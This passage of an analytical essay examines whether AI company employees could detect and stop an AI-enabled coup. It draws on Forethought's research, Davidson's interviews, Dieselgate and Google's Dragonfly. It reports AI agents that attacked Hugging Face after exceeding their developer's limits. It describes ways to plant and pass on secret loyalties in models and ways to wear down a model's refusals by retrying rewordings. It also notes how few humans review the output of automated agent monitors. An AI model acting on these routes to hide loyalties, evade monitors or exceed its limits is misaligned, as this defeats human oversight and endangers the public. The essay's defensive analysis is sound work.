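The company's share of objectors would probably end up closer to 10% than to 16%, since recruits would have heard why their predecessors left and joined anyway. The last row shows what a public resignation might achieve if the leavers persuaded one in five of the 70 colleagues who had not objected before. That is possible if they explain their reasons well, but support from people who already agreed with them would not be enough. Hubinger's support for Coxon was valuable, for example, but he seems to have held his views already.

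The percentages also understate the loss because, as in Hirschman's school, the first to leave are likely to be the most outspoken. Some who stay can't easily risk a conflict with their employer. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, for example, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job.

Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. Even if the true figure is half that, people with qualms leave often enough for the selection effect to matter. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Nobody can know whether they would have sided with the board in November 2023, because they had already left.

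When officers resign in protest, they also leave fewer objectors behind, but not as many can leave at once, and their replacements come from a corps that has taught everyone the same norms. A company can hire whomever it likes, so an AI employee who suspects a power grab should usually report it before she resigns, while she can still see the evidence. Staff can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, which puts pressure on leaders without changing who works there. The threat does little against a plotter who would be happy to see them go.

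### Do secrets leave with the staff?

Daniel Filan makes the AXRP interview's best case for movement between companies, arguing that companies struggle to keep big secrets when staff often switch employers. He is confident, for instance, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still use the transformer, the standard design for language models, because outsiders would have heard about a radical change. He also thinks movement helps stop any one company from getting far ahead, and so makes it harder for one to seize power.

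Davidson accepts only part of this. He thinks staff would talk about an announced plot whether or not anyone changed jobs. He agrees that job changes may even out the competition, but says much of the protection would come from having two separate companies. Each could train its AI independently and use it to check the other's for secret loyalties. The armed forces could also use both, so that one company's system controlled a robot and the other's could shut it down.

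Filan's point about secrets deserves a little more credit than Davidson gives it. If five people knew of a plot, and each had the 67% chance of staying two years that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI's recruits, the chance that at least one would leave within two years is 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. In practice, a plotter would choose people who were unlikely to leave, and pay them to stay. Anyone who did leave would have a reason to keep quiet, because they had helped with the plot. Turnover is more useful among people who only saw something odd, because a new job frees them from a boss who told them not to worry about it.

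Security measures weaken this check. Davidson wants companies to separate the teams that train a model from the teams that test it, so that nobody can teach the model to pass the tests. But separation also means that each person who quits knows less. Hundreds of people know a model's architecture, so how long it stays secret is a poor guide to how long a secret known to five people would last.

The claim about narrowing leads depends on which way researchers move. When they leave the strongest company for weaker ones, they take know-how with them and the gap shrinks. But Anthropic has been gaining researchers much faster than Google DeepMind, and that kind of movement could just as easily help a leading company pull further ahead.

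A company could learn more from staff departures by letting an outside evaluator interview everyone who leaves a job that gave them access to training data or model weights. Someone who has just resigned has less to fear from her old boss, and may mention an odd approval or a missing log that she had never thought worth reporting. The company would have to waive her confidentiality agreement for the interview, and the evaluator would need to be free to report what it heard to the board.

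## How would a researcher recognise an illegitimate instruction?

Staff can refuse, report or resign over an illegitimate instruction only if they recognise it as one. Soldiers get some help from the rule that they must refuse orders that anyone of ordinary sense would know are criminal. AI researchers would seldom receive such a plainly criminal instruction, and anyone planning a power grab has good reason to avoid giving them one.

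### Why the soldier's test works

Suppose an officer orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner whose hands are tied. The soldier can see the whole act, it looks wrong without any explanation, and it is legally murder. He doesn't need to know why the officer wants the prisoner dead, because no reason would make it legal. The drone operators in the Caribbean, by contrast, could see the boats but couldn't tell by looking whether the strikes were legal.

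An engineer often has none of this help in technical work. If she adds 3,000 examples to a training set, she sees only a file, and any harm would come months later, when someone else uses the finished model. The examples may not look wrong, because a company can reasonably want its own internal model to follow senior managers' instructions. No statute mentions secret loyalties, so she can't consult the law to find out whether she has helped build one into a model.

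Some instructions to engineers, such as breaking into an election office's computers, are as clearly illegitimate as an order to shoot a prisoner. But a careful plotter would ask for things that sound like ordinary work.

### Four reasonable requests

Imagine that the managers of an AI company make four requests over a year, each to a different team:

| Request | Ordinary reason | Check it removes | Version that keeps the check |
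|---|---|---|---|
| Give executives direct access to the model without its safety restrictions | They have to decide whether to release it | Executives no longer need staff to run the model for them | A second person approves each session |
| Delete internal logs after 30 days instead of a year | Privacy | Nobody can reconstruct later what an executive did | Delete customers' data but keep the records of executives' use |
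| Cut the staff who can inspect the model's weights from 200 to 20 | Security, since fewer people could steal them | Fewer people might notice a change | Reserve some of the 20 places for people who report to the board |
| Train the internal model to defer more readily to named managers | It wastes time by querying valid instructions | The model stops querying those managers | Exempt anything that affects training, logs or access |

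A good engineer might agree to any one of these changes, and many companies have probably made similar ones for honest reasons. Once all four are in place, however, an executive can instruct an unrestricted model that rarely questions him, few people can inspect the model, and the record is deleted within a month.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems "on security or productivity grounds". In one of its scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers notice the problem and argue for ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity, which is a legitimate concern. The system will then follow unethical instructions if they are legal, including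 one to put a secret loyalty into the next model.

The last column of the table suggests a practical test, in which the engineer proposes a safer version of the request. A manager with an honest reason should usually accept a version that serves that reason and preserves oversight. Protecting customers' privacy, for example, doesn't require deleting the record of what the chief executive did. If the manager rejects the safer version without explaining why, that is some evidence that his stated reason isn't the real one, though he might only be impatient. Acceptance doesn't prove the request is legitimate either, because a clever plotter would accept one or two of the changes.

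### How many alarms would be false?

Even a vigilant workforce would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is illegitimate, and that staff flag 90% of the illegitimate requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are illegitimate and staff flag 90 of them. They also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or under 2%, are correct.

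These numbers are invented, and 1 in 1,000 is probably far too high for a normal company. If only 1 request in 100,000 were illegitimate, about 1 flag in 5,600 would be correct. Staff who are repeatedly wrong about their managers will probably flag fewer requests, which would lower the 90% detection rate.

Military law accepts that soldiers will fail to recognise many illegitimate orders. Suppose soldiers refuse only plainly criminal orders, and as a result refuse 30% of illegitimate orders and 1 in 10,000 legitimate ones. With the same starting rate of illegitimate orders, three in four refusals would be correct. That rule makes sense for an army that needs people to obey quickly. It would suit an AI company poorly, because a single illegitimate change to a model could cause serious harm and researchers following the rule would carry out most such changes.

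A company can do better if a flag leads to a quiet second look instead of an accusation. A reviewer who is as accurate as the staff and makes independent mistakes will uphold 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 250 of the false ones, so about 1 in 4 of the upheld flags will be correct. But a reviewer who asks the same manager and hears the same ordinary reason will tend to make the same mistakes as the staff.

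Seeing several requests together helps more. Suppose 1 company in 1,000 has a plotter, who would make all four requests within a year. Suppose any other company has a 30% chance of making each request for innocent reasons, and these chances are independent.

| Requests that one person has seen | Chance that the company has a plotter |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.3% |
| Two | 1.1% |
| Three | 3.6% |
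| All four | 11% |

The 11% is too high for a real company, because innocent reasons for the requests tend to occur together. A serious leak, for example, might lead to both tighter access and new rules on logs. Still, someone who sees all four requests has good grounds to ask questions, while a team that sees only its own has almost none.

### The Manhattan Project's compartments

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much work people can do without knowing what it is for. It employed 130,000 workers at its peak, according to the US Department of Energy. The Nuclear Museum describes General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, as the only person who knew about all of it. Workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs, which they could discuss only with designated supervisors.

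About 10,000 young women, many just out of high school, operated the machines at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, managers told them they were making "some sort of catalyst" that would be very important in the war. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* adds that some remembered co-workers disappearing from their jobs, often because they had been too inquisitive. The women learned what they had been making when the bomb fell on 6 August 1945. Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, was at first glad that the war might be over, but then she thought about the dead and, she said later, "didn't much like that idea that I had a part in it."

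The operators ran the machines more efficiently than the scientists did, partly because they reported problems to a supervisor instead of trying to fix them. So a manager doesn't necessarily lose much by keeping workers ignorant, at least when the work is turning dials.

Scientists, however, resisted the compartments. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on weekly colloquia because people needed to exchange ideas to solve hard problems. The Atomic Heritage Foundation explains that the most senior scientists wore white badges, which admitted them to the colloquia, and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Because the physicist Joseph Rotblat knew this, he could decide to leave Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on building one. An operator at Oak Ridge, who did not know the goal, could not have made that decision.

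The project was not a power grab, since an elected president had authorised it, so it is evidence only about secrecy. It suggests that researchers who design the training at AI companies will probably know roughly what they are building, while people who label data, run servers or approve access may not. The project's secrecy also depended on the army controlling where people lived, travelled and posted their letters, and no AI company has that control.

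### Volkswagen's engineers

The Volkswagen engineers who developed the software behind the Dieselgate scandal knew it was for cheating emissions tests. They began developing it in 2006, according to a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. On the road, cars with the software sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

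The software came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and had an innocent name, the "acoustic function", but engineers who examined it could tell what it was for. In May 2006 one emailed colleagues that it was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that it existed to defeat the test, and that they absolutely could not use it in its current form. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected to it with their supervisors' support, and the matter went up to the head of the engine development department. He met them in November, decided to go ahead, and in effect told them not to get caught. Another argument in October 2007 ended the same way.

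The Volkswagen engineers could recognise the wrongdoing as easily as a soldier can recognise a plainly criminal order. They could read the code, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a car that is clean only during tests. American law called such software a "defeat device" and forbade the sale of cars that used it. Recognising the problem did not stop the scheme, which ran until 2015 and came to light only after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Involving another company did not add a check either. According to the Department of Justice, the contractor IAV knew that the cars failed the standards and helped to design the software. Volkswagen was convicted of three felonies.

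Volkswagen's software is the closest of the three cases to a secret loyalty, which would also have to get through testing undetected. The case suggests that some of the engineers who built the loyalty would know what it was, whatever their managers called it, but that colleagues who saw only the test results would not.

### Google's Dragonfly

Dragonfly was a censored search engine that Google secretly developed for China. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 staff knew about the plan. Its sources were four people who worked on the project, one of whom, the engineer Yonatan Zunger, gave his name. Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions.

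By Zunger's account, Scott Beaumont, the manager in charge, kept the teams apart and discouraged them from communicating except through his own staff, even about technical matters. Leaders often avoided written notes. Some staff heard that they would lose their jobs if they discussed the project with outsiders. Zunger's task was to write the privacy review, and when Beaumont heard which risks the reviewers meant to check, he reportedly said, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger planned to present the findings to Google's leaders, including its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The meeting was repeatedly postponed, and it took place in June 2017 without anyone telling him.

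Staff also had trouble checking who had approved the work. Beaumont told them that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wanted to return to the Chinese market, but they had instructions not to raise it with Brin, Pichai or the company's chief lawyer. Brin later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly before the press revealed it in August 2018. Two of the sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views. Pichai did back the project, however, so Beaumont was not acting on his own.

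Nearly all of Google's engineers could read most of the company's source code, but most staff didn't know to look for Dragonfly until it was in the news. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over the project, writes in The Intercept (2018) that he and his colleagues then found a list of forbidden search terms that included "human rights" and "Nobel prize", and that the system linked searches to users' phone numbers.

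No American law plainly prohibited Dragonfly, so those who objected had to argue from their own values, which is harder than pointing to a statute. Poulson's managers argued back. By his account, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told him that the search engine would censor only a small number of queries and compared Chinese surveillance to secret American warrants. An engineer who questioned a secret loyalty would probably hear similar arguments.

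### Lines fixed in advance

In the AXRP interview, Davidson advises employees to ask themselves early, "what's going to be my line?" His examples of what might cross it include the company becoming less open about what it is training its AI to value, and signs that the AI is becoming loyal to the company or to particular people. An engineer who has chosen her line beforehand doesn't have to decide while a manager is giving her a good reason to comply and her shares are at stake. If colleagues set the same line, they also know when to expect one another to object.

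A plotter who knows exactly where the line is can stop just short of it. A vague line is no better, because managers can always argue that they have not crossed it. Google had published principles for its AI work by June 2018, while Dragonfly was under way. About 1,400 employees then signed a protest letter, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership* reproduces. They wrote that the project's progress showed "the Principles alone are not enough" and that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work.

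A rule is more useful if staff can check it without guessing at anyone's motives. They can check "nobody can change the weights alone" this way, but not "the model must serve humanity". Under car emissions rules, a carmaker had to describe and justify every device that altered how its emissions controls worked. An AI company could similarly keep a list, open to its technical staff, of every training step that makes a model treat named people differently. An engineer who found a step missing from the list would not have to prove a plot, because the omission itself would break the rule.

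Such a list would have drawbacks. Staff would forget to add things, so many omissions would be innocent, and the list would show a thief where to look. A company can also lie in its declaration, as Volkswagen did. But the engineers who wrote the software would know that the declaration was false, so they would still know more than they would without the rule.

### Positive assurance

Lines work only if someone sees them crossed, so Davidson also wants staff to seek "positive affirmation" that nobody is building a secret loyalty into a system. Engineers would then treat missing evidence as a reason to ask, and because the checks would be routine, they could ask without accusing anyone. He suggests calling the aim "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its makers say it does and that nobody has tampered with it.

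Evidence of this kind could include a record of who changed the training data, an independent review of the training code, and tests of the finished model. Davidson also suggests that companies deposit copies of their models' weights in secure storage outside their control. A plotter could not then delete the evidence, and testers could examine the model again years later with better methods. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a company might deposit a different model from the one it was running. A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, would mostly solve this, because any change to the weights would change the hash. The company would still have to hash the weights it was really using.

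Such checks would take little time. If 500 insiders each spent two hours a month on them, the total would be about 12,000 hours a year, the work of seven people. Security is a more serious problem. Wide access to training records makes it easier to steal them or to learn how to evade the tests, so a company has good reason to refuse access.

The assurance may also be unreliable. Google told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly, but TechSpot (2019) reports that insiders had noticed about 900 changes to the project's code between December and February, when the work had supposedly stopped. Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation". The changes may only have been cleanup, but most staff had no way to tell.

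Even with full access, nobody can yet promise that a model has no secret loyalty. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears, but Davidson says this work mainly illustrated models going wrong by accident. Few people have studied how to find a loyalty that a skilled person is deliberately hiding. Until more do, an honest assurance can cover only how a company trained its model and who could have interfered.

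### Someone to ask

A soldier who doubts an order can ask a military lawyer. Google's protesters wanted something similar, and their letter asked for ombudspeople to look into staff concerns and for employees to have a real say in choosing them. They also asked for "ethical test cases", published assessments of past projects, which would build up the precedents that AI developers lack.

Of these remedies, a named person deals best with the four requests. Each team could ask about its own request without accusing anyone, and the person who heard from all of them would be the first to see the pattern. To make sure that person hears about every request, a company could automatically notify them of any change to access, logs or the model's deference, instead of waiting for someone to feel uneasy.

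The main burden is the reviewer's time. If illegitimate requests are 1 in 1,000 and each flag in the earlier example took two hours to examine, the reviewer would spend about 113 hours, including time on false alarms, for each illegitimate request found. That is a reasonable use of time. At 1 in 100,000, it would take more than 11,000 hours, and the company would be tempted to cut the job after a few years without finding one.

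The person a researcher asks must also be independent. Company lawyers represent the company, and they may pass on what an employee tells them to the executive she is worried about. Hegseth dismissed the senior military lawyers he found inconvenient, and Google's leaders met without their own privacy reviewer. An AI company could protect this adviser's independence by having the board appoint them, requiring an outside evaluator's consent to dismiss them, and forbidding project leaders to stop staff from asking them for advice. It should also give the adviser formal authority to investigate, because SB 53 protects a report to a colleague only if the colleague has that authority.

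## How many people would have to cooperate?

An engineer who recognises an illegitimate request can stop it only if the plotter needs her help or silence. The more people he needs, the more likely one of them is to refuse or expose him. This check, distributed refusal, has limited even dictators. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Vladimir Putin can't collect taxes or hold all the guns himself. AI could weaken the check by doing the work of people who might have refused.

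### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plan needs n people, and each of them refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. All of them agree with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person would independently refuse with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99% for a plan that needs 100 people and 23% for a plan that needs 5. The chance falls below half once the plan needs fewer than 14. For a five-person plan to have a 99% chance of meeting a refusal, the professional ethos would have to be strong enough that each person refuses with a probability of 60%, which is twelve times as high. The plotter also chooses the five people, and if he picks friends who would each refuse with a probability of only 1%, the chance that any of them does is about 5%.

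Real workplaces are less helpful than the formula. Colleagues hear the same cover story from the same managers, so their decisions are correlated. Suppose the story is good enough half the time to convince everyone, and the rest of the time each person refuses with a probability of 10%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that someone among 100 people refuses drops from 99% to 50%. For five people it hardly changes. (Correlation can also help the public, because an open refusal may encourage others who, as Singh found with soldiers, were waiting to see what their colleagues would do.)

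The formula also assumes that a single refusal ends the plan. If the plotter can simply ask somebody else, he loses only a little time, and the danger to him is that a refuser tells someone who can act. Let r be the chance that a refuser does so. For each post he keeps asking until a person either agrees or reports him, so he fills the post safely with probability

(1 − p) / (1 − p + pr)

and fills all n posts safely with that probability raised to the power n. The table uses p = 5% throughout.

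| Assumption | Chance of stopping or exposing a plan that needs 100 people | The same for 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals are independent, and one is enough | 99% | 23% |
| Half the time, a shared cover story convinces everyone | 50% | 20% |
| The plotter replaces refusers, and 1 in 5 of them reports him | 65% | 5% |
| The plotter replaces refusers, and they all keep quiet | 0% | 0% |

A refusal that goes unreported does not stop a plotter who can find a replacement, however many people he needs. In the five-person plot, the chance of exposure rises from 5% to 23% if every refuser reports. If instead half the staff refuse and 1 in 5 refusers still report, it rises to 60%, and if half refuse and all of them report, it rises to 97%. An ethos that taught staff only to refuse, and not to report, would lose most of its value.

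### Why a plotter might need fewer people

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, and each one damages distributed refusal in a different way.

AI workforces loyal to one leader reduce the number of people who would have to cooperate. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers, officials and engineers. If AI could do their jobs, he could replace them with systems whose loyalty somebody sets in training. The three researchers don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since many people would press for AI that follows the law. But leaders have real authority, and it is hard to specify which should take priority when instructions, laws and ethics conflict. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state.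 Nobody has settled which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This could happen even if no one was planning a coup when the robots were built.

Secret loyalties reduce p, because people can't refuse to take part in something they don't know about. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant one in a prominent model unnoticed, since it would take a lot of technical work. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people help to develop a model such as GPT-5, and that any of them might notice and report it. If AI did the research, those people would no longer be there to notice. A chief executive could tell one generation of models to make the next one loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until one was running military equipment. The officials who bought the equipment and the soldiers who relied on it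 would be cooperating with him without knowing it.

A leader with exclusive access to powerful AI can more easily overcome the people who still refuse to cooperate. Davidson gives the example of a leader who diverts 1% of his company's computing power to planning a takeover. Davidson thinks that share could one day do the work of a million talented people. The leader could also use the AI to work out how to make AI systems loyal to him without anyone else being able to detect it. Companies often restrict access for good reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, to its own staff and selected partners, because criminals would also have wanted to use it. If a company later restricted a more dangerous model to a few of its own people, the chief executive would probably still have access.

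The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. It shows how a very small group could seize power once such AI exists, but not how soon that will be.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI research is automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and graded its AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. The scale comes from the nonprofit Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one.

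| Measure | Definition | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude "leads" (AL4) | Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Research at AL3 or above | Claude does at least large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 90% in August | Anthropic |
| Fully autonomous research (AL5) | Claude finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved | None | Anthropic |
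| Code that Claude writes | Share of the code that Anthropic merges, meaning accepts into its own software | Over 80% in May | Anthropic |
| Speed of model improvement | Pace in October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher share, which may reflect a different way of counting. Either figure is weak evidence about refusal, which depends more on who decides what the code should do than on who types it.

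The 26% figure doesn't show how many people still see the work. A task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, so a company could in principle automate a great deal without losing any witnesses. But one supervisor can now do what used to take a team, so fewer people see each piece of work. Anthropic's index, which measures shares of work, would be more useful for judging the danger of a power grab if the company also published how many people must approve a change to a model.

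*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that outsiders' evidence on this kind of automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. METR's review of Anthropic is a partial exception. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and scores for unreleased models and interviewing staff before publishing in November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's model development to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, far above METR's estimate for the company as a whole.

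Anthropic could redact what METR wrote, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how close the company is to needing very few people.

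### Are people still needed?

For now, AI companies clearly still need human researchers. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also saw signs that autonomous work could soon play a larger role. Anthropic reported in June that Claude still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

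People have also become the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

These figures show that the work would stall without people, but those people might not notice if something were wrong. A reviewer who has 40 changes in her queue and a manager asking why the agents are idle can approve every change without understanding any of them. The pressure on her will grow as the models get faster. Companies will want to remove the bottleneck, and the obvious way is to let AI review the code as well.

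Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how few people may be checking their work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action first, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Mint describes the system as a way to catch threats and gradual misbehaviour by agents. If an executive gave the agents improper instructions, whoever configures the monitor and reads the 50 transcripts would be among the few people in a position to notice.

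### An ethos with a deadline

Anthropic thinks it is heading for a future in which people keep control over the direction of the work, and a company of 100 does what used to take 10,000 or more. Suppose a plot would need the help of 1 employee in 20, and each person asked has a 5% chance of refusing. At the larger company, that is 500 people, and at least one refusal is practically certain. At the smaller company, it is five people, and the chance of a refusal falls to 23%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

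As a plotter needs fewer insiders, each remaining one matters more, until the plotter needs none and the insiders' professional norms no longer matter. Staff who want to prevent a power grab have the most influence while the company still depends on them, and they could use some of it to make sure the company keeps depending on people for certain decisions.

In their Forethought recommendations, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all of the work, and want employees to keep their influence once the company could replace them. Davidson says in the 80,000 Hours interview that much depends on how a company automates. It could automate each team's work and leave people in charge of that team, or have all the AI report to one person at the top. Both arrangements might produce the same model at about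 the same speed, but under the second, a plotter at the top would need no one else's cooperation.

AI staff could adopt a specific norm of refusing to help remove the last human approval over a model's training, weights or logs. Such a request is easy to recognise, and it comes while the company still needs engineers to carry it out. Soldiers have no equivalent norm, because an officer has to carry out a lawful order to introduce the drone that replaces his unit.

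Forethought's researchers accept that many safeguards would make companies less productive, and they urge work on less burdensome ones because a leader can more easily abolish a rule that everyone finds annoying. Even a well-meaning company will be tempted to drop human approvals that slow it down when it is losing a race, and staff whose shares will be worth more if it wins may agree.

### Rivals, and everyone outside

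A competitor could expose a plot that a company's own staff had missed. Davidson argues for having two independent developers check each other's models, because secret loyalties are less likely than accidental flaws to be shared. Two companies using similar methods may well make the same mistake. But if one chief executive plants a secret loyalty in his company's models, that is little reason to think his rival has done the same. If each company independently had a 10% chance of hiding one, both would do so only 1% of the time.

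This is a good reply while several companies are at about the same level, but Davidson worries that they may not be. Training costs keep rising, and the first company to automate its research could get far ahead. If a company made two years' progress in one, as METR estimates Anthropic now does, it would gain a year on any competitor that stayed at the old pace. Competitors are automating too, so the gap may not grow. A rival also needs to inspect the model closely, and companies don't usually give competitors that kind of access to their most valuable product.

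People outside the company are a larger obstacle. A chief executive who wants to rule a country needs its armed forces to buy his systems, or at least not to stop him. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says armies are likely to use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, and that it may be very hard to make them all secretly obey one person. Contractors might have people or other AI systems review the designs, and armed forces already check for foreign tampering. After a coup, the new ruler would still face strikes, and crowds that human soldiers are reluctant to shoot.

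These people are a strong check on anyone who tries to seize power soon, but a weaker one on a plotter who can wait. Davidson expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because AI developers know the work so well and automating it would be so lucrative. Armies and the wider economy would follow. A loyalty planted in AI systems in the meantime could stay hidden for years, until robots had replaced the soldiers and strikers who would have resisted. The check inside the companies could therefore fail before anything outside looked different.

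Filan suggested to Davidson that fear of their own AI might deter plotters, since a chief executive whose AI can hide its loyalty from every tester should wonder whether it is also hiding something from him. Filan argued that if the executive put the chance at 1 in 20, he would be risking a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have trained the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests of its own, which the AI had never seen and might fail. He did grant that a leader who worried about hidden disloyalty would hesitate to push his systems into the armed forces. That is some comfort, but it depends on the plotter being careful, and people who attempt coups are presumably less cautious than average.

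### Machines that refuse

Davidson is more hopeful and argues that AI could refuse more reliably than humans. American soldiers are strongly committed to democracy, he told 80,000 Hours, but some might support a coup if the government seemed corrupt and failing. Engineers can design an AI's dispositions from scratch and test them in a very wide range of situations. If they solved the technical problems, people could be more confident that an AI army would refuse to join a coup than they can ever be about a human army.

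He is talking about what may be possible, and AI companies are still some way from achieving it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had not learned to stay within the limits their developer intended, although no plotter was directing them.

Even well-trained systems would refuse differently from soldiers. Ten thousand soldiers make 10,000 separate judgements, whereas 10,000 copies of one model come closer to repeating a single judgement. If an argument persuades one copy, it will probably persuade most of them. A plotter can also reword a refused request and try again. Each additional person a plot needs makes it less likely to succeed, but each additional attempt on a model makes it more likely. Suppose a model refuses an improper request 99% of the time. If a plotter tries 100 wordings and the attempts are independent, the chance that the model complies at least once is 1 − 0.99^100,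 or 63%.

A soldier would remember being asked to join a mutiny and would have to report it under military law, but an AI system remembers and reports such requests only if somebody has built it to. Forethought recommends that companies log how people use their models internally and have the models alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. If a model refused 99% of these requests and reported each refusal, 100 attempts would produce 99 reports on average. Reporting would probably do more good than raising the refusal rate to 99.9%, which would still leave the plotter about a 10% chance of getting help at least once in 100 attempts.

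A rule that AI must follow the law also leaves gaps. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself, so their list of rules prohibits it separately. They also want AI to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security. One would want similar norms among the staff, but the company can train these norms into AI and test for them.

### Who writes the refusals?

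At present the company decides how its AI should behave by writing a document called a model specification and training the AI to follow it. The chief executive can usually have the document changed, so a model that would refuse to help him today may not refuse after its next round of training. In military systems the government also has a say, and since the September ruling against Anthropic it can treat a refusal it didn't agree to as tampering with the product.

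Davidson has suggested that the AI's "highest master" could instead be a set of laws such as the Constitution, or the combined wishes of a very wide group of people. In the second case, the AI would accept a fundamental change only after checking that the group had agreed to it. He suggested to Filan that where the law is unclear, the AI could act on its prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith, a condition included in case the judges join the plot.

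The hardest cases remain unsettled. Davidson imagines California trying to secede illegally but with wide support across the country. Human soldiers would work out what to do at the time, unit by unit and perhaps badly. The designers of an AI army would already have decided, possibly without realising it, because the systems have to do something. Davidson thinks they cannot avoid this decision. It seems wrong to leave it to a few engineers and their chief executive, even if they mean well. Elected legislators would have a much better claim to make it, and outside groups could then test whether the AI follows it.

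Someone has to be able to correct the rules, whoever writes them, because the first version will contain mistakes. Wiblin argued that even the company that built a military AI must not be able to change its values, because that would be an unacceptable vulnerability. Taken literally, this would make every mistake permanent. A compromise is to let several people from separate institutions change the rules, but only together. Suppose five people have to approve a change, and each independently has a 50% chance of rejecting an improper one. There is then a 97% chance that at least one of them rejects it. If each also rejected 5% of proper changes by mistake, 23% of proper changes would fail the first time, and the people proposing them would have to explain them better and try again.
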